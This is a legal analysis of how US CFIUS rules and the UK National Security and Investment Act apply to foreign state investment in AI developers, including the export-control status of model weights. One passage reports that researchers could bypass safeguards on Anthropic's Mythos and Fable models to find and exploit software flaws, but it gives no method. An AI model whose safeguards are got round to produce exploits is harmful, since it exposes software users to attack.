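Some investors from close allies are exempt from the rules on covered investments. By 2022, the Treasury's list of "excepted foreign states" named Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but no Gulf state. To qualify, at least 75 percent of an investor's directors, and at least 75 percent of its board observers, must be nationals of the United States or an excepted state. Every foreign shareholder with 10 percent or more must also come from an excepted state or meet similar tests of its own, so a British investment company with a 12 percent Emirati shareholder would fail. Other qualifying investors must own at least 80 percent of the investor if it is an unlisted company, or a majority if it trades mainly on an exchange in the United States or an excepted state. Serious past violations of CFIUS, sanctions or export rules can also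 disqualify an investor. An investor that meets all these conditions is still subject to review if it could gain control.

Foreign money can also reach a developer through an American investment fund, in which limited partners supply the money and a general partner manages it. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* allows a foreign limited partner to sit on the fund's advisory board without making a covered investment, provided that a general partner who is not a foreign person has exclusive management of the fund. The limited partner must not control the fund's investment decisions, be able to dismiss the general partner on its own, or receive technical information or any of the other listed rights in the developer. These conditions do not limit how much of the fund's money it may supply. A sovereign wealth fund could therefore provide most of the capital for a Californian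 fund that invests in AI developers, and such layers can make the real investor harder to identify.

The often-cited exemption for passive holdings of 10 percent or less applies only to the test for control, so an investor with 4 percent and an observer seat cannot use it to avoid review as a covered investment. The percentage refers to votes, so a fund could own non-voting shares worth a third of a developer and still be at zero. Shares that vote only where the law requires, such as one of Anthropic's classes, might count under a strict reading, because the definition of a voting interest includes the right to vote on "other matters affecting the entity".

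The 10 percent rule also requires the investor to have no purpose other than passive investment and to do nothing inconsistent with it. A fund that pressed a developer's managers to build a data center in the fund's home country could lose the exemption. CFIUS would still have to show that the fund could control the company or had one of the listed forms of access, rights or involvement.

Booker and Warren rely instead on the clause about evasion. In both of the regulation's examples of evasion, a foreign company secretly gives money to an American, who buys shares on the company's behalf. An investor that openly and permanently gives up its board rights is doing something different, because the rules themselves exclude stakes without such rights. The clause would fit better if the investor gave up the rights on paper but kept them through a private understanding.

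Once CFIUS has cleared a foreign fund's 4 percent stake and observer seat, the fund may buy another 5 percent without making a new covered investment, provided that it gains no additional access, rights or involvement. The fund may become far more important to the company's finances without triggering another review. However, CFIUS can review a new board seat given to an existing foreign shareholder, even if no shares change hands.

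CFIUS may consider the rights an investor would gain from a convertible instrument, such as a note that later turns into shares, before the conversion happens. Its decision depends on how soon the instrument may convert, whether the investor can trigger the conversion, and whether it is already possible to determine what the investor would receive. If a fund can convert its notes into half of a company at any time after six months, CFIUS may consider those future rights immediately. If conversion depends on an event outside the fund's control and the number of shares is unknown, CFIUS will usually wait, but it can review the conversion when it happens.

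CFIUS cannot review an ordinary loan by itself, even if the lender takes security over the company's assets. It can review the loan when default or another condition creates a significant possibility that the lender will gain control, or will obtain shares along with the rights that make a covered investment. It can act earlier if the loan resembles an investment, for instance by giving the lender a share of profits or a board seat. A state fund could therefore lend a developer billions for computing, and gain considerable leverage over it, long before CFIUS had jurisdiction.

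Some transfers of technology involve no investment. Buying a piece of software without the staff, customer lists or other assets of the business that made it is not a takeover that CFIUS can review, and neither is licensing a company's technology for manufacturing. A foreign buyer's purchase of a copy of a model's weights would probably not be one either. This supports the case for regulating technology directly, since an investor could obtain by contract what CFIUS would stop it from obtaining by buying shares. But if the American company in a joint venture contributes enough property, technology and other assets to make up a US business, CFIUS can review a foreign partner's control of the venture, even if the partners plan to operate abroad.

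### When the parties must file

The parties to a deal must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing if the deal meets either of two tests. Both tests apply only to deals that the committee already has jurisdiction to review.

One test, in eCFR's *Substantial interest*, concerns foreign governments. The investor must acquire at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business, and a single foreign state must hold at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. Regional and national governments of the same country count together.

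States often invest through several companies, and how their stakes are counted can decide whether they meet the threshold. If a state owns 75 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of the investor, the holding company is treated as owning all of the investor, so the state's interest is 75 percent. If the holding company owns only 49 percent, the two figures are multiplied, and the state's interest is 36.75 percent, which is below the threshold. For a fund run by a general partner, only the state's interest in the general partner counts. A government could supply 90 percent of the fund's money and still fall outside the test if private managers owned the general partner.

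CFIUS can waive this duty for an investor that has a record of cooperation and shows that its government does not direct its investments. The committee granted no waivers in 2025.

The other test concerns technology. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing if the US company develops or produces a critical technology that it would need government authorization to export to the investor, even if no export is planned. The test applies to the investor, based on its main place of business, and to anyone who holds 25 percent or more of its votes. There is no minimum stake, so buying 1 percent with an observer seat could require a filing. There are exceptions for certain funds under American management, for takeovers by excepted investors, and for technology that qualifies for particular export license exceptions. One example in the regulation is unreliable because it still refers to an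 older test, based on a list of industries, that is no longer in the rule.

Under a rule that the Treasury published in the Federal Register (2024), parties that fail to make a mandatory filing face a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was previously $250,000. The increase does not affect a billion-dollar investment in an AI developer, because the maximum penalty was already the value of the deal. Parties described 51 of the 140 declarations that CFIUS assessed in 2025 as mandatory. That year, CFIUS formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing and was still investigating others that companies had reported themselves.

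### One state fund and three possible stakes

Suppose an investment company wholly owned by a Gulf government, with no general partner, wants to invest in an American developer worth $200 billion. The developer is a TID US business because of its chatbot users' health data. The table applies the rules to three possible stakes, assuming that the investor receives only what the headings describe.

| | 3 percent, no votes | 3 percent, observer seat | 26 percent, with votes |
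|---|---|---|---|
| Could the fund gain control? | No | No | Possibly, depending on the other shareholders |
| Is it a covered investment? | No | Yes | No, votes alone are not enough |
| Must the parties file because a government owns the fund? | No | No, the stake is below 25 percent | Yes, if the fund could gain control |
| Must they file because of technology? | No | Only if exporting the developer's technology to the fund would need authorization | Only if the fund could gain control and such an export would need authorization |
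| Can CFIUS review the deal if nobody files? | No | Yes | Yes, if the fund could gain control |

Each 3 percent stake would cost about $6 billion. If the stake carried no votes or other rights, the fund could complete its purchase without ever contacting CFIUS. If it came with an observer seat, the parties could still choose not to file unless the technology test applied, but CFIUS could open a review years later. The seat would have the same effect in a $6 million investment.

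Whether the parties must file for the 26 percent stake, worth $52 billion, depends partly on who holds the remaining votes. If thousands of small shareholders held them, the fund could be a dominant minority, and the parties would have to file. If the founders held 50.1 percent, as they do on general matters at Anthropic, the fund could lose every ordinary vote. It might then have neither control nor a covered investment, and the duty to file would not apply even though the stake exceeded 25 percent. An investor spending $52 billion would probably want a board seat, which would bring the deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction and create the duty to file. Even without a seat, not filing would be a large risk, since the maximum penalty would be $52 billion.

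The two 3 percent stakes would look identical from outside. A press release might announce the fund's $6 billion investment but omit the clause in a private letter that gave it an observer seat. To tell the stakes apart, a regulator would need the share purchase agreement, the company's charter, any side letters, and a list of everyone who attends board meetings. To check for other kinds of access, it would also need records of technical briefings and of the fund's consultations with company executives. Loan agreements and convertible notes could contain further rights, and data center contracts might give the fund's affiliates a say in how the company stores its data. For the 26 percent stake, the regulator would also need a full list of shareholders and their votes, and documents showing who owns the fund.

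CFIUS can ask for much of this even if nobody has filed. Under the 2024 rule, it may request information to find out whether it has jurisdiction, whether the deal may raise national security concerns, and whether the parties had to file. It can also question others, such as the banks that arranged the deal, and issue subpoenas where appropriate. The penalty for a material misstatement or omission in reply to a formal written request can be up to $5 million. But the committee must first have reason to think that the deal may be within its jurisdiction and may raise security concerns, and for a minority stake the evidence is often in private documents it has not seen.

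Officials also have to choose which deals to pursue. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions through tips, press reports, commercial databases, intelligence and other sources. It looked more closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked the parties to file in nine.

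## How a model's export-control status affects the duty to file

CFIUS defines critical technologies by reference to the lists that other departments use to control exports, so a change in export law can change which investors must file even if the investment rules stay the same. The status of advanced AI models under export law has changed repeatedly since January 2025. On paper, the most advanced closed models were probably critical technologies for most of that time, but they probably have not been since 19 November 2026.

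### How the definition works

eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* sets out six categories, most of which concern weapons, nuclear equipment and dangerous biological agents. Two could cover an AI model. One takes in items on the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An item on that list counts only if the department controls it for particular reasons, among them multilateral agreements and "reasons relating to regional stability or surreptitious listening". The other category is emerging and foundational technologies "controlled under section 1758" of the Export Control Reform Act.

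If a model is a critical technology, CFIUS can review a stake that gives an investor access to technical information about it, and the parties must file if exporting the technology to that investor would need government authorization. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 800.254*, a Commerce Department license is such an authorization, so the duty to file depends partly on which countries the license requirement covers. If the department required a license only for exports to China, a fund from Abu Dhabi could take an observer seat without having to file on account of the technology, whereas a requirement covering every country could trigger the duty for investors from anywhere.

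Export law also contains exceptions that let companies ship controlled items without a license, but most of them do not remove the duty to file. In one of the regulation's examples (eCFR), the parties must file even though the company could use such an exception to send its technology to the investor's country.

The duty to file generally depends on the technology's status on the date the parties sign a binding agreement. For example, a foreign company might agree to buy 10 percent of an American manufacturer and appoint two directors. If the government adds one of the manufacturer's products to its munitions list before the deal closes, the parties do not have to file, because the product was not a critical technology when they signed. CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. By the same logic, parties who sign while a technology is controlled would probably have to file even if the government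 lifts the control a week later.

### Model weights on the control list

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, first put model weights on the list in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt largely with chips but also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced models to anyone in any country. BIS reasoned that even an export to a trusted ally carried some risk, because a thief could copy the weights and send them around the world instantly.

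According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the new entry on the list, 4E091, covered closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of how capable a model was.

A common approximation shows what size of model this means:

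training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (10^26 divided by 6 × 10^12).

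| Parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 8 trillion |

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with two trillion parameters that used 100 billion at a time would belong in the first row of the table, not the last. An investor therefore could not have worked out a model's status from its total size, and would have had to ask the developer how much computing its training took.

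Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that, even above the threshold, the controls did not apply to open-weight models or to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. If a rival released a more powerful open-weight model, the entry could have stopped covering a closed model, and a foreign investor in the closed model's developer might no longer have had to file. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, since the weights stay with the developer.

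The amendments in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) place the license requirement for model weights in section 742.6 of the export regulations. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* describes the controls in that section as serving regional stability. Weights under entry 4E091 therefore appear to have met the CFIUS definition through its reference to "regional stability".

Because the license requirement was worldwide, the filing duty formally covered investors from friendly countries too. Suppose a Japanese company bought 1 percent of a developer whose model was above the threshold, and received an observer seat. Under one of the rule's exceptions, the developer could have sent the model's weights to the Japanese company without a license if the company stored them securely. But the CFIUS filing test recognizes only a few exceptions, and this one, which was new in 2025, is not among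 them, so the parties would still have had to file.

### A rule that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule required exporters to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, but left its text in the Code of Federal Regulations. At Senator Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined whether the department could do this by press release.

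The GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the promise not to enforce was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The department had not submitted it to Congress before it took effect, as the Act requires. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed entry 4E091 from the regulations. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, adds that BIS deleted the regional stability license requirement for model weights.

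On paper, a deal signed between 15 May 2025 and 18 November 2026 required a filing if it gave a foreign investor control of, or a covered investment in, the developer of a model that the entry covered. OpenAI and Anthropic announced very large rounds with foreign state investors in that period. If one of those investors received an observer seat or technical information, and the entry covered the developer's weights, the parties should have filed.

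An investor that did not file could argue that the Commerce Department, which issues export licenses, had told everyone to disregard the requirement. It could add that the GAO was deciding whether Congress had received proper notice, not interpreting the investment rules. The wording of the filing test is against the investor, because the test depends on whether an authorization "would be required", not on whether anyone would enforce the requirement. But a penalty would be hard to defend, because Commerce sits on CFIUS and the committee would be punishing companies for relying on one of its own members.

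The deletion of entry 4E091 matters more for future deals. A technical briefing on a model no longer gives CFIUS jurisdiction over a fund's non-voting stake, unless the model is a critical technology for some other reason. A research laboratory with no user data may no longer be a TID US business.

In a press release, BIS (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries from using advanced American chips remotely, and its effect on investment review may have been incidental.

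The same rule may create filing duties for developers that design their own chips. It requires a license to export advanced AI chips to five more countries, including Singapore, because of the risk of diversion there. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but the funds GIC and Temasek are Singaporean. If a developer designed such chips and gave either fund an observer seat, the parties would probably have to file because of the chips, even though its model weights no longer create that duty.

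### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, while entry 4E091 was still in the regulations, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order against Anthropic in the form of an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them.

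According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Someone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic responded that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the license requirement for one of the models, Mythos 5, in a second letter. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which lifted the requirement for named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not relax the requirement for Fable 5. The department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

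The first letter had two legal grounds, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, in Cyber Security News. One was a provision on exports that might help foreign military intelligence services. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act is codified as section 4817, and the CFIUS definition includes technologies "controlled under section 1758".

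On a literal reading, the two models were therefore critical technologies from 12 to 30 June. The license requirement applied to every foreign person, so any foreign investor that signed an agreement for a covered investment in Anthropic in those weeks would have had to file. The relaxation of 26 June would not have changed this for an investor that was not on the list of named organizations. This is a legal inference, and Mayer Brown's analysis of the letter does not discuss CFIUS.

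Section 1758 may not cover the models. It concerns technology, which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the letter did not identify any item for which the models were needed. They also write that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. If the models were not technology in the legal sense, the department could not control them under that section, and the corresponding part of the CFIUS definition would not apply.

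The letter also treated access to a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the department's earlier position. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had long held that a foreigner's use of software on an American server was not an export if the foreigner could not download it. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. Even in November, BIS restricted remote computing by requiring licenses for the chips in foreign data centers, which does not depend on treating access as an export. However, this objection is weaker than the one about technology because the letter also covered ordinary exports of the models. A court could have rejected the restriction on access and still found that Anthropic needed a license to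 send its weights abroad.

The letter's effect is also uncertain because it went to one company and cited two powers. One of these, the provision on military intelligence, restricts what people may do with an item but does not make the item an emerging technology. If only that ground was valid, the letter would not have made the models critical technologies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority. The letter's withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide.

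The literal reading still seems better as long as the letter was valid. The CFIUS definition refers to control under section 1758 without requiring a published entry on a list, and the department expressly said it was using that section. But penalizing an investor for missing this would be harsh, because the investor would have had to know the legal basis of a letter addressed to someone else.

Few deals probably depended on the answer. Anthropic announced its $65 billion round in May, and a control imposed in June would not have affected investors who had already signed. It might have affected a shareholder that gained an observer seat during those weeks, because a change in an existing investor's rights can also require a filing. If the models' training had exceeded 10^26 operations, their weights were probably already critical technologies under entry 4E091, so the letter mattered mainly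 to anyone who thought the unenforced rule no longer applied.

### What would settle the question

BIS was preparing another rule when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" reached the White House office that reviews regulations on 4 June. In its public summary, the government said only that the rule would make changes based on section 1758. It is unclear whether the rule covers AI models, and whether BIS has since issued, dropped or changed it. The timing is weak evidence of a connection with Anthropic, because the summary dates from the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, a year before the dispute.

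A rule could settle the status of models by adding an entry to the control list with a technical threshold, the reason for control and the countries affected. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that BIS keeps for items not yet classified elsewhere, so that all developers would at least know what level of capability worries the government. If BIS gave regional stability or section 1758 as its reason, models above the threshold would clearly be critical technologies. The choice of countries would determine which investors had to file. Controls limited to China and other embargoed countries would leave out most of the state funds that have invested in American developers.

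The Treasury could resolve the other doubts with guidance on the investment rules. It would need to explain whether a letter to a single company can make that company's product a critical technology, and whether a control counts while the responsible department refuses to enforce it. It could also confirm that it will not pursue parties who failed to file because of entry 4E091. Restoring CFIUS's reach over investors who receive technical briefings would require a new export control or a change to the definition, not just guidance.

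Kirkland & Ellis advises parties to check the export classification of a company's technology early in a deal. For an AI developer, that means recording each model's status on the day of signing, including any unpublished letters from the Commerce Department. If a model's status is unclear and the investor will receive an observer seat or technical access, filing a short declaration costs far less than the penalty for failing to make a required filing.

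## What the UK's National Security and Investment Act catches

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, UK ministers list the business activities they consider sensitive. Anyone buying a large enough stake in a company that carries out any of these activities must get approval first. The UK's definition of the AI sector does not depend on export controls, whereas in the United States a change in those controls can decide which investors in an AI developer must file. UK ministers can also examine many deals outside the list, including some in which nobody buys shares.

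### Deals that investors must notify

The Act requires investors to notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sectors, including defence, energy and AI. An investor must notify before its share of a company's shares or votes rises above 25 or 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent. It must also notify before it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. An investor that goes from 30 to 40 percent usually has no new duty to notify, because it crosses none of the percentage thresholds.

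The Act counts shares and votes separately, so an investor that buys 30 percent of a company's shares without any votes still crosses the first threshold. The US filing test for foreign governments counts only votes. The British percentage is based on the shares' nominal value, a fixed face value that may have little to do with their price. In a company with several classes of shares, an investor could own a third of the economic value but much less than a quarter of the nominal capital.

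If an investor completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is legally void, though the investor can apply for approval afterwards. The investor also risks a penalty of up to £10 million or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, but White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) reports that the government has never imposed one for failing to notify.

These duties apply to buyers of any nationality. A British pension fund that buys 26 percent of a company in the AI sector has to notify just as a fund from Abu Dhabi would, and the Act has no equivalent of the American list of excepted states.

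### Deals that ministers can call in

The government can "call in" a deal for a full assessment, whether or not anyone has notified it. To do so, the minister must reasonably suspect that someone has gained control of a company or asset, or is about to, and that this may create a risk to national security. "Control" is broader here than in CFIUS law because it includes the ability "materially to influence the policy" of a company.

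Material influence has no minimum percentage. In an example from the UK government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, an investor buys 20 percent of a company and becomes its largest shareholder. Officials may decide that the investor has material influence because its status and expertise affect what the other shareholders do. A right to appoint directors could also give an investor such influence.

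This test comes closer than the American rules to covering the "soft power" that worried Amodei. Unlike involvement under the US rules, material influence can concern any part of a company's policy, such as which governments may use its models. British officials can also consider an investor's reputation, even though it would not appear in a contract. But the influence must result from a "right or interest" that the investor acquires in relation to the company. A fund does not acquire a right just because the company hopes it will invest next year. The government would have a stronger case against a fund that had already lent the company money and could withdraw it.

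Ministers can call in a completed deal within six months of learning about it, but no later than five years after it took place. If a fund gained material influence over a developer in January 2025 and ministers found out in March 2027, they would have until September 2027 to call in the deal. The five-year limit does not apply to deals that are void because the investor failed to notify. CFIUS has no deadline for reviewing deals that nobody filed.

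An investor can remove this uncertainty by notifying voluntarily. Once officials accept a notification as complete, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment, which can take another 75 working days, or longer if the investor agrees. The government may then issue a final order, a binding decision that imposes conditions on the deal or blocks it. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports a median of 122 working days from notification to final order.

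The call-in power also covers foreign companies that operate in the UK or supply goods or services to people there. An American developer with British customers therefore qualifies even if it has no British office, and ministers could in principle call in a Gulf fund's purchase of material influence over OpenAI. They might struggle to get the evidence, because the Act lets them demand information from people abroad only in certain circumstances. They could not demand it from a foreign investor with no British business that buys shares in an American company, but they could still demand it from the developer if it carried on business in the UK.

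### Whether a general-purpose developer belongs to the AI sector

The current definition is in *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, part of the regulations that list the 17 sectors. It describes AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things "with a view to achieving a specific objective":

- perceive environments through data
- interpret data with automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities
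- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

A large language model probably meets this description. It takes in text or images, processes them in a way meant to resemble reasoning and communication, and predicts what should come next. Each task a user gives the model supplies a "specific objective", though a developer might object that a general-purpose model has none.

Under the schedule, a company belongs to the sector only if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use AI, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. Training a model to draft letters and answer questions about history serves none of these purposes.

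However, the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance on the 17 sectors gives examples that make the purposes quite broad. Identification includes speech recognition and image classification, and cyber security includes finding vulnerabilities. A developer that built a voice mode for its chatbot or sold a tool for finding software flaws would probably be in the sector. It would not matter if this were a small part of its business, because officials look at the specific work a company does.

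A developer is harder to classify if it trains a model for general use and its customers choose to use it for cyber security. The schedule refers to the purposes for which the company carries on its work, which suggests that a model's ability to find security flaws is not enough. The guidance refers to whether the company's AI work is "used for" one of the listed applications, so the customers' choices might count. The schedule is the law, so a developer could reasonably rely on it, but one that advertised its model to security teams would find it difficult to deny that cyber security was a purpose of its work. A laboratory with an unreleased text model and no products has the best argument that the schedule does not cover it.

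The company must also do the listed work in the UK. If an American developer trains its models in California and merely sells access to British customers, an investor in it has no duty to notify, but ministers can still call in the investment.

A developer with a research laboratory in London may be different, depending on how it has arranged its companies. Suppose the laboratory is a separate British company wholly owned by an American parent. Under the Act, an investor gains indirect control of a subsidiary only through a chain of majority stakes. An investor who bought 51 percent of the parent would therefore gain control of the laboratory, and would have to notify if the laboratory did listed work. With 26 percent, the investor would not control the laboratory and would have to notify only if the parent itself did listed work in the UK.

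### The change announced in March 2026

The current definition can also cover companies not usually considered AI developers, such as a retailer that adapts image-recognition software to track its stock. The UK government announced on 12 March 2026, in *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, that it would remove "off-the-shelf" AI from mandatory notification and focus on companies that develop or modify advanced AI.

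The decision followed a consultation in which 25 responses addressed AI. The government's response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), records that some respondents thought the government's first draft would still capture routine, low-risk business activities. Some wanted a threshold based on computing power, like the one in the American entry for model weights. Others wanted to exclude companies that use another firm's AI under license.

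The government agreed to exclude licensed third-party AI, the use of AI for routine business, and certain modifications and tests that companies carry out when deploying a system. It did not commit to a computing threshold. It also promised to reconsider which kinds of testing should count, after respondents suggested focusing on sensitive work such as safety and security testing of frontier models. The acquisition of a small British company that tests such models for their developers could therefore still require notification, even if the company trains no models of its own.

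The change narrows the sector for companies that only use AI, but it may widen it for general-purpose developers. The government plans to cover companies that "create or modify the AI systems themselves", and its description of the new definition does not mention the three purposes. If the final regulations drop them, a company that trains general-purpose models in the UK will clearly be in the sector, whether or not a feature such as voice mode serves one of those purposes. The government estimated that its proposed changes to all the sectors combined could add about 35 notifications a year or remove about 10, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

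The changes require secondary legislation, which the government promised in March to put before Parliament later in the year. It had not done so by 14 July, when the Cabinet Office said in a press release that the government still intended to. On 28 September, Dan Spacie still described the update as subject to secondary legislation in *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, written for the defence think tank RUSI. The plan had no confirmed timetable when Louise Haigh became the minister responsible in July. The existing definition, with its three purposes, applies until new regulations come into force.

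### Know-how and model weights

The Act also gives ministers power over assets. These include land, equipment and "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value, such as trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. The owner does not have to sell the asset. The government's guidance confirms that a contract giving a company the right to use another firm's equipment is enough.

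Ministers used this power in 2022 to stop a Chinese company from licensing vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) describes the technology as know-how relating to SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, two sensors that capture and process images on the same chip. The case involved no sale of a company, and the university kept its technology. A later notice records that the government varied the order.

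The Act does not name model weights, but they fit the same provisions because they are information with economic value, and a license to run a model on one's own computers is a right to use them. If a British developer licensed its weights to a state-owned data center company in the Gulf, ministers could call in the license as they did Manchester's, provided they suspected a security risk. CFIUS probably could not review a similar deal by an American developer.

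The power may extend to American models too. Information counts as a qualifying asset if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there. A developer that answers British customers' questions from a data center in Texas uses its weights to supply a service in the UK. On that reading, ministers could call in a license of those weights to a company in a third country, although an order might be hard to enforce against two foreign companies.

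The Act's wording is so broad that it might cover ordinary customers, such as a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot. The firm acquires a contractual right and can, in a sense, use the model, but a sensible reading is that it buys a service and gains no right in the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Even if a court disagreed, ministers would need to suspect a risk to national security before intervening, and few subscriptions create one. The Act also exempts most purchases that individuals make for private purposes.

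The Act's power over assets may not protect model weights, because parties currently have no duty to notify the government when they sell or license an asset. The government may first learn of a deal after the buyer has the file, when an order may come too late. Ministers could reduce this risk without a new Act of Parliament, because the existing one lets them make regulations requiring notification for specified kinds of asset.

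The power also depends on someone acquiring a right or interest. A hacker who copies the weights acquires neither, and nor, probably, does a shareholder who picks up training methods in conversation with engineers. A side letter entitling the shareholder to receive and use technical information would be different.

### What the figures show

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, 16 percent more than in the previous year. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), the government issued 60 call-in notices and made nine final orders. One order blocked a deal, and the other eight allowed deals to go ahead with conditions.

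The blocked deal also involved assets rather than shares. Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, a Chinese company, and a planned British joint venture wanted to acquire tangible and intangible assets from Versarien, a British maker of advanced materials. Since the Manchester case involved no shares either, ministers have clearly been willing to use their strongest remedy against technology transfers as well as takeovers.

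The AI sector's share of call-ins fell from 21 percent in 2024-25 to 7 percent in 2025-26, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). It was 15 percent in 2023-24. These shares represent about six deals in 2023-24, ten or more in 2024-25, and about four of the 60 called in during 2025-26. The 2024-25 estimate is based on around 49 notified deals that the government called in, plus any that it found itself.

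The reform of the AI definition cannot explain the fall, because the old definition applied throughout. Officials may have become less worried about AI deals, or investors may have proposed fewer worrying ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many AI deals the government reviewed each year and how risky they were. The labels also make the comparison harder, because one deal can belong to several sectors and companies that build or run AI systems may also operate data centers. Data infrastructure's share of call-ins rose from 11 to 30 percent over the same period. If eight of those cases had also carried the AI label, AI's share would have been 20 percent.

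The figures are even less informative about general-purpose developers, because a call-in under the AI heading might concern a maker of facial recognition cameras or warehouse robots. The count of final orders also leaves out investors who withdrew before the government reached a decision. The fall is therefore poor evidence that Britain has relaxed its scrutiny of companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, or that such companies pose less risk.

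None of the nine final orders in 2025-26 came under the AI heading, and no published notice from any year names a developer of general-purpose models. The closest is the Manchester order, which concerned machine vision. Ministers have also made orders on related technologies, including the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing firm, and an investor's purchase of a further 48.9 percent of the chip design company Agile Analog.

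Buyers linked to the UK accounted for 52 percent of call-ins and five of the nine final orders. Some of these buyers may have had foreign partners or owners, because the government can link one deal to several countries. Chinese-linked buyers accounted for 2 percent of accepted notifications but 30 percent of call-ins and three final orders. The law treats all nationalities alike, but an investor's links to China evidently affect how officials judge the risk.

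The statistics are only weak evidence of whether screening drives investors away. Baker McKenzie's lawyers suggest that the Act may have made Chinese investors less keen to invest, because their share of call-ins has fallen from 41 percent over two years. Notifications rose by 46 percent over the same period, but 72 percent of those accepted in 2025-26 involved buyers linked to the UK, so the total is a poor measure of foreign investment.

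The government called in six deals that nobody had notified, after finding them through its own market monitoring, and issued final orders on three of them. It would usually have to find small stakes in AI developers the same way.

### A state fund with 3 percent

Suppose the Gulf government's investment company from the American example buys into a British developer in the AI sector. The table covers a case where the investor starts with no holding, the percentages match the shares' nominal value, and ministers suspect a security risk.

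| | Must the fund notify? | Can ministers call the deal in? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, no votes | No | Only if the fund gains material influence |
| 3 percent, observer seat | No | Only if the fund gains material influence |
| 26 percent, no votes | Yes | Yes |
| License to run the model, no shares | No | Yes |

In the United States, an observer seat alone would bring the 3 percent stake within CFIUS's jurisdiction. In the UK, officials would have to show that the seat and the fund's other rights together allowed the fund to influence the company's policy. A silent observer might learn a great deal without giving the fund that influence. Ministers could use the asset power if the fund also gained a right to use what it learned, but not if it gained only a general impression of the company's plans.

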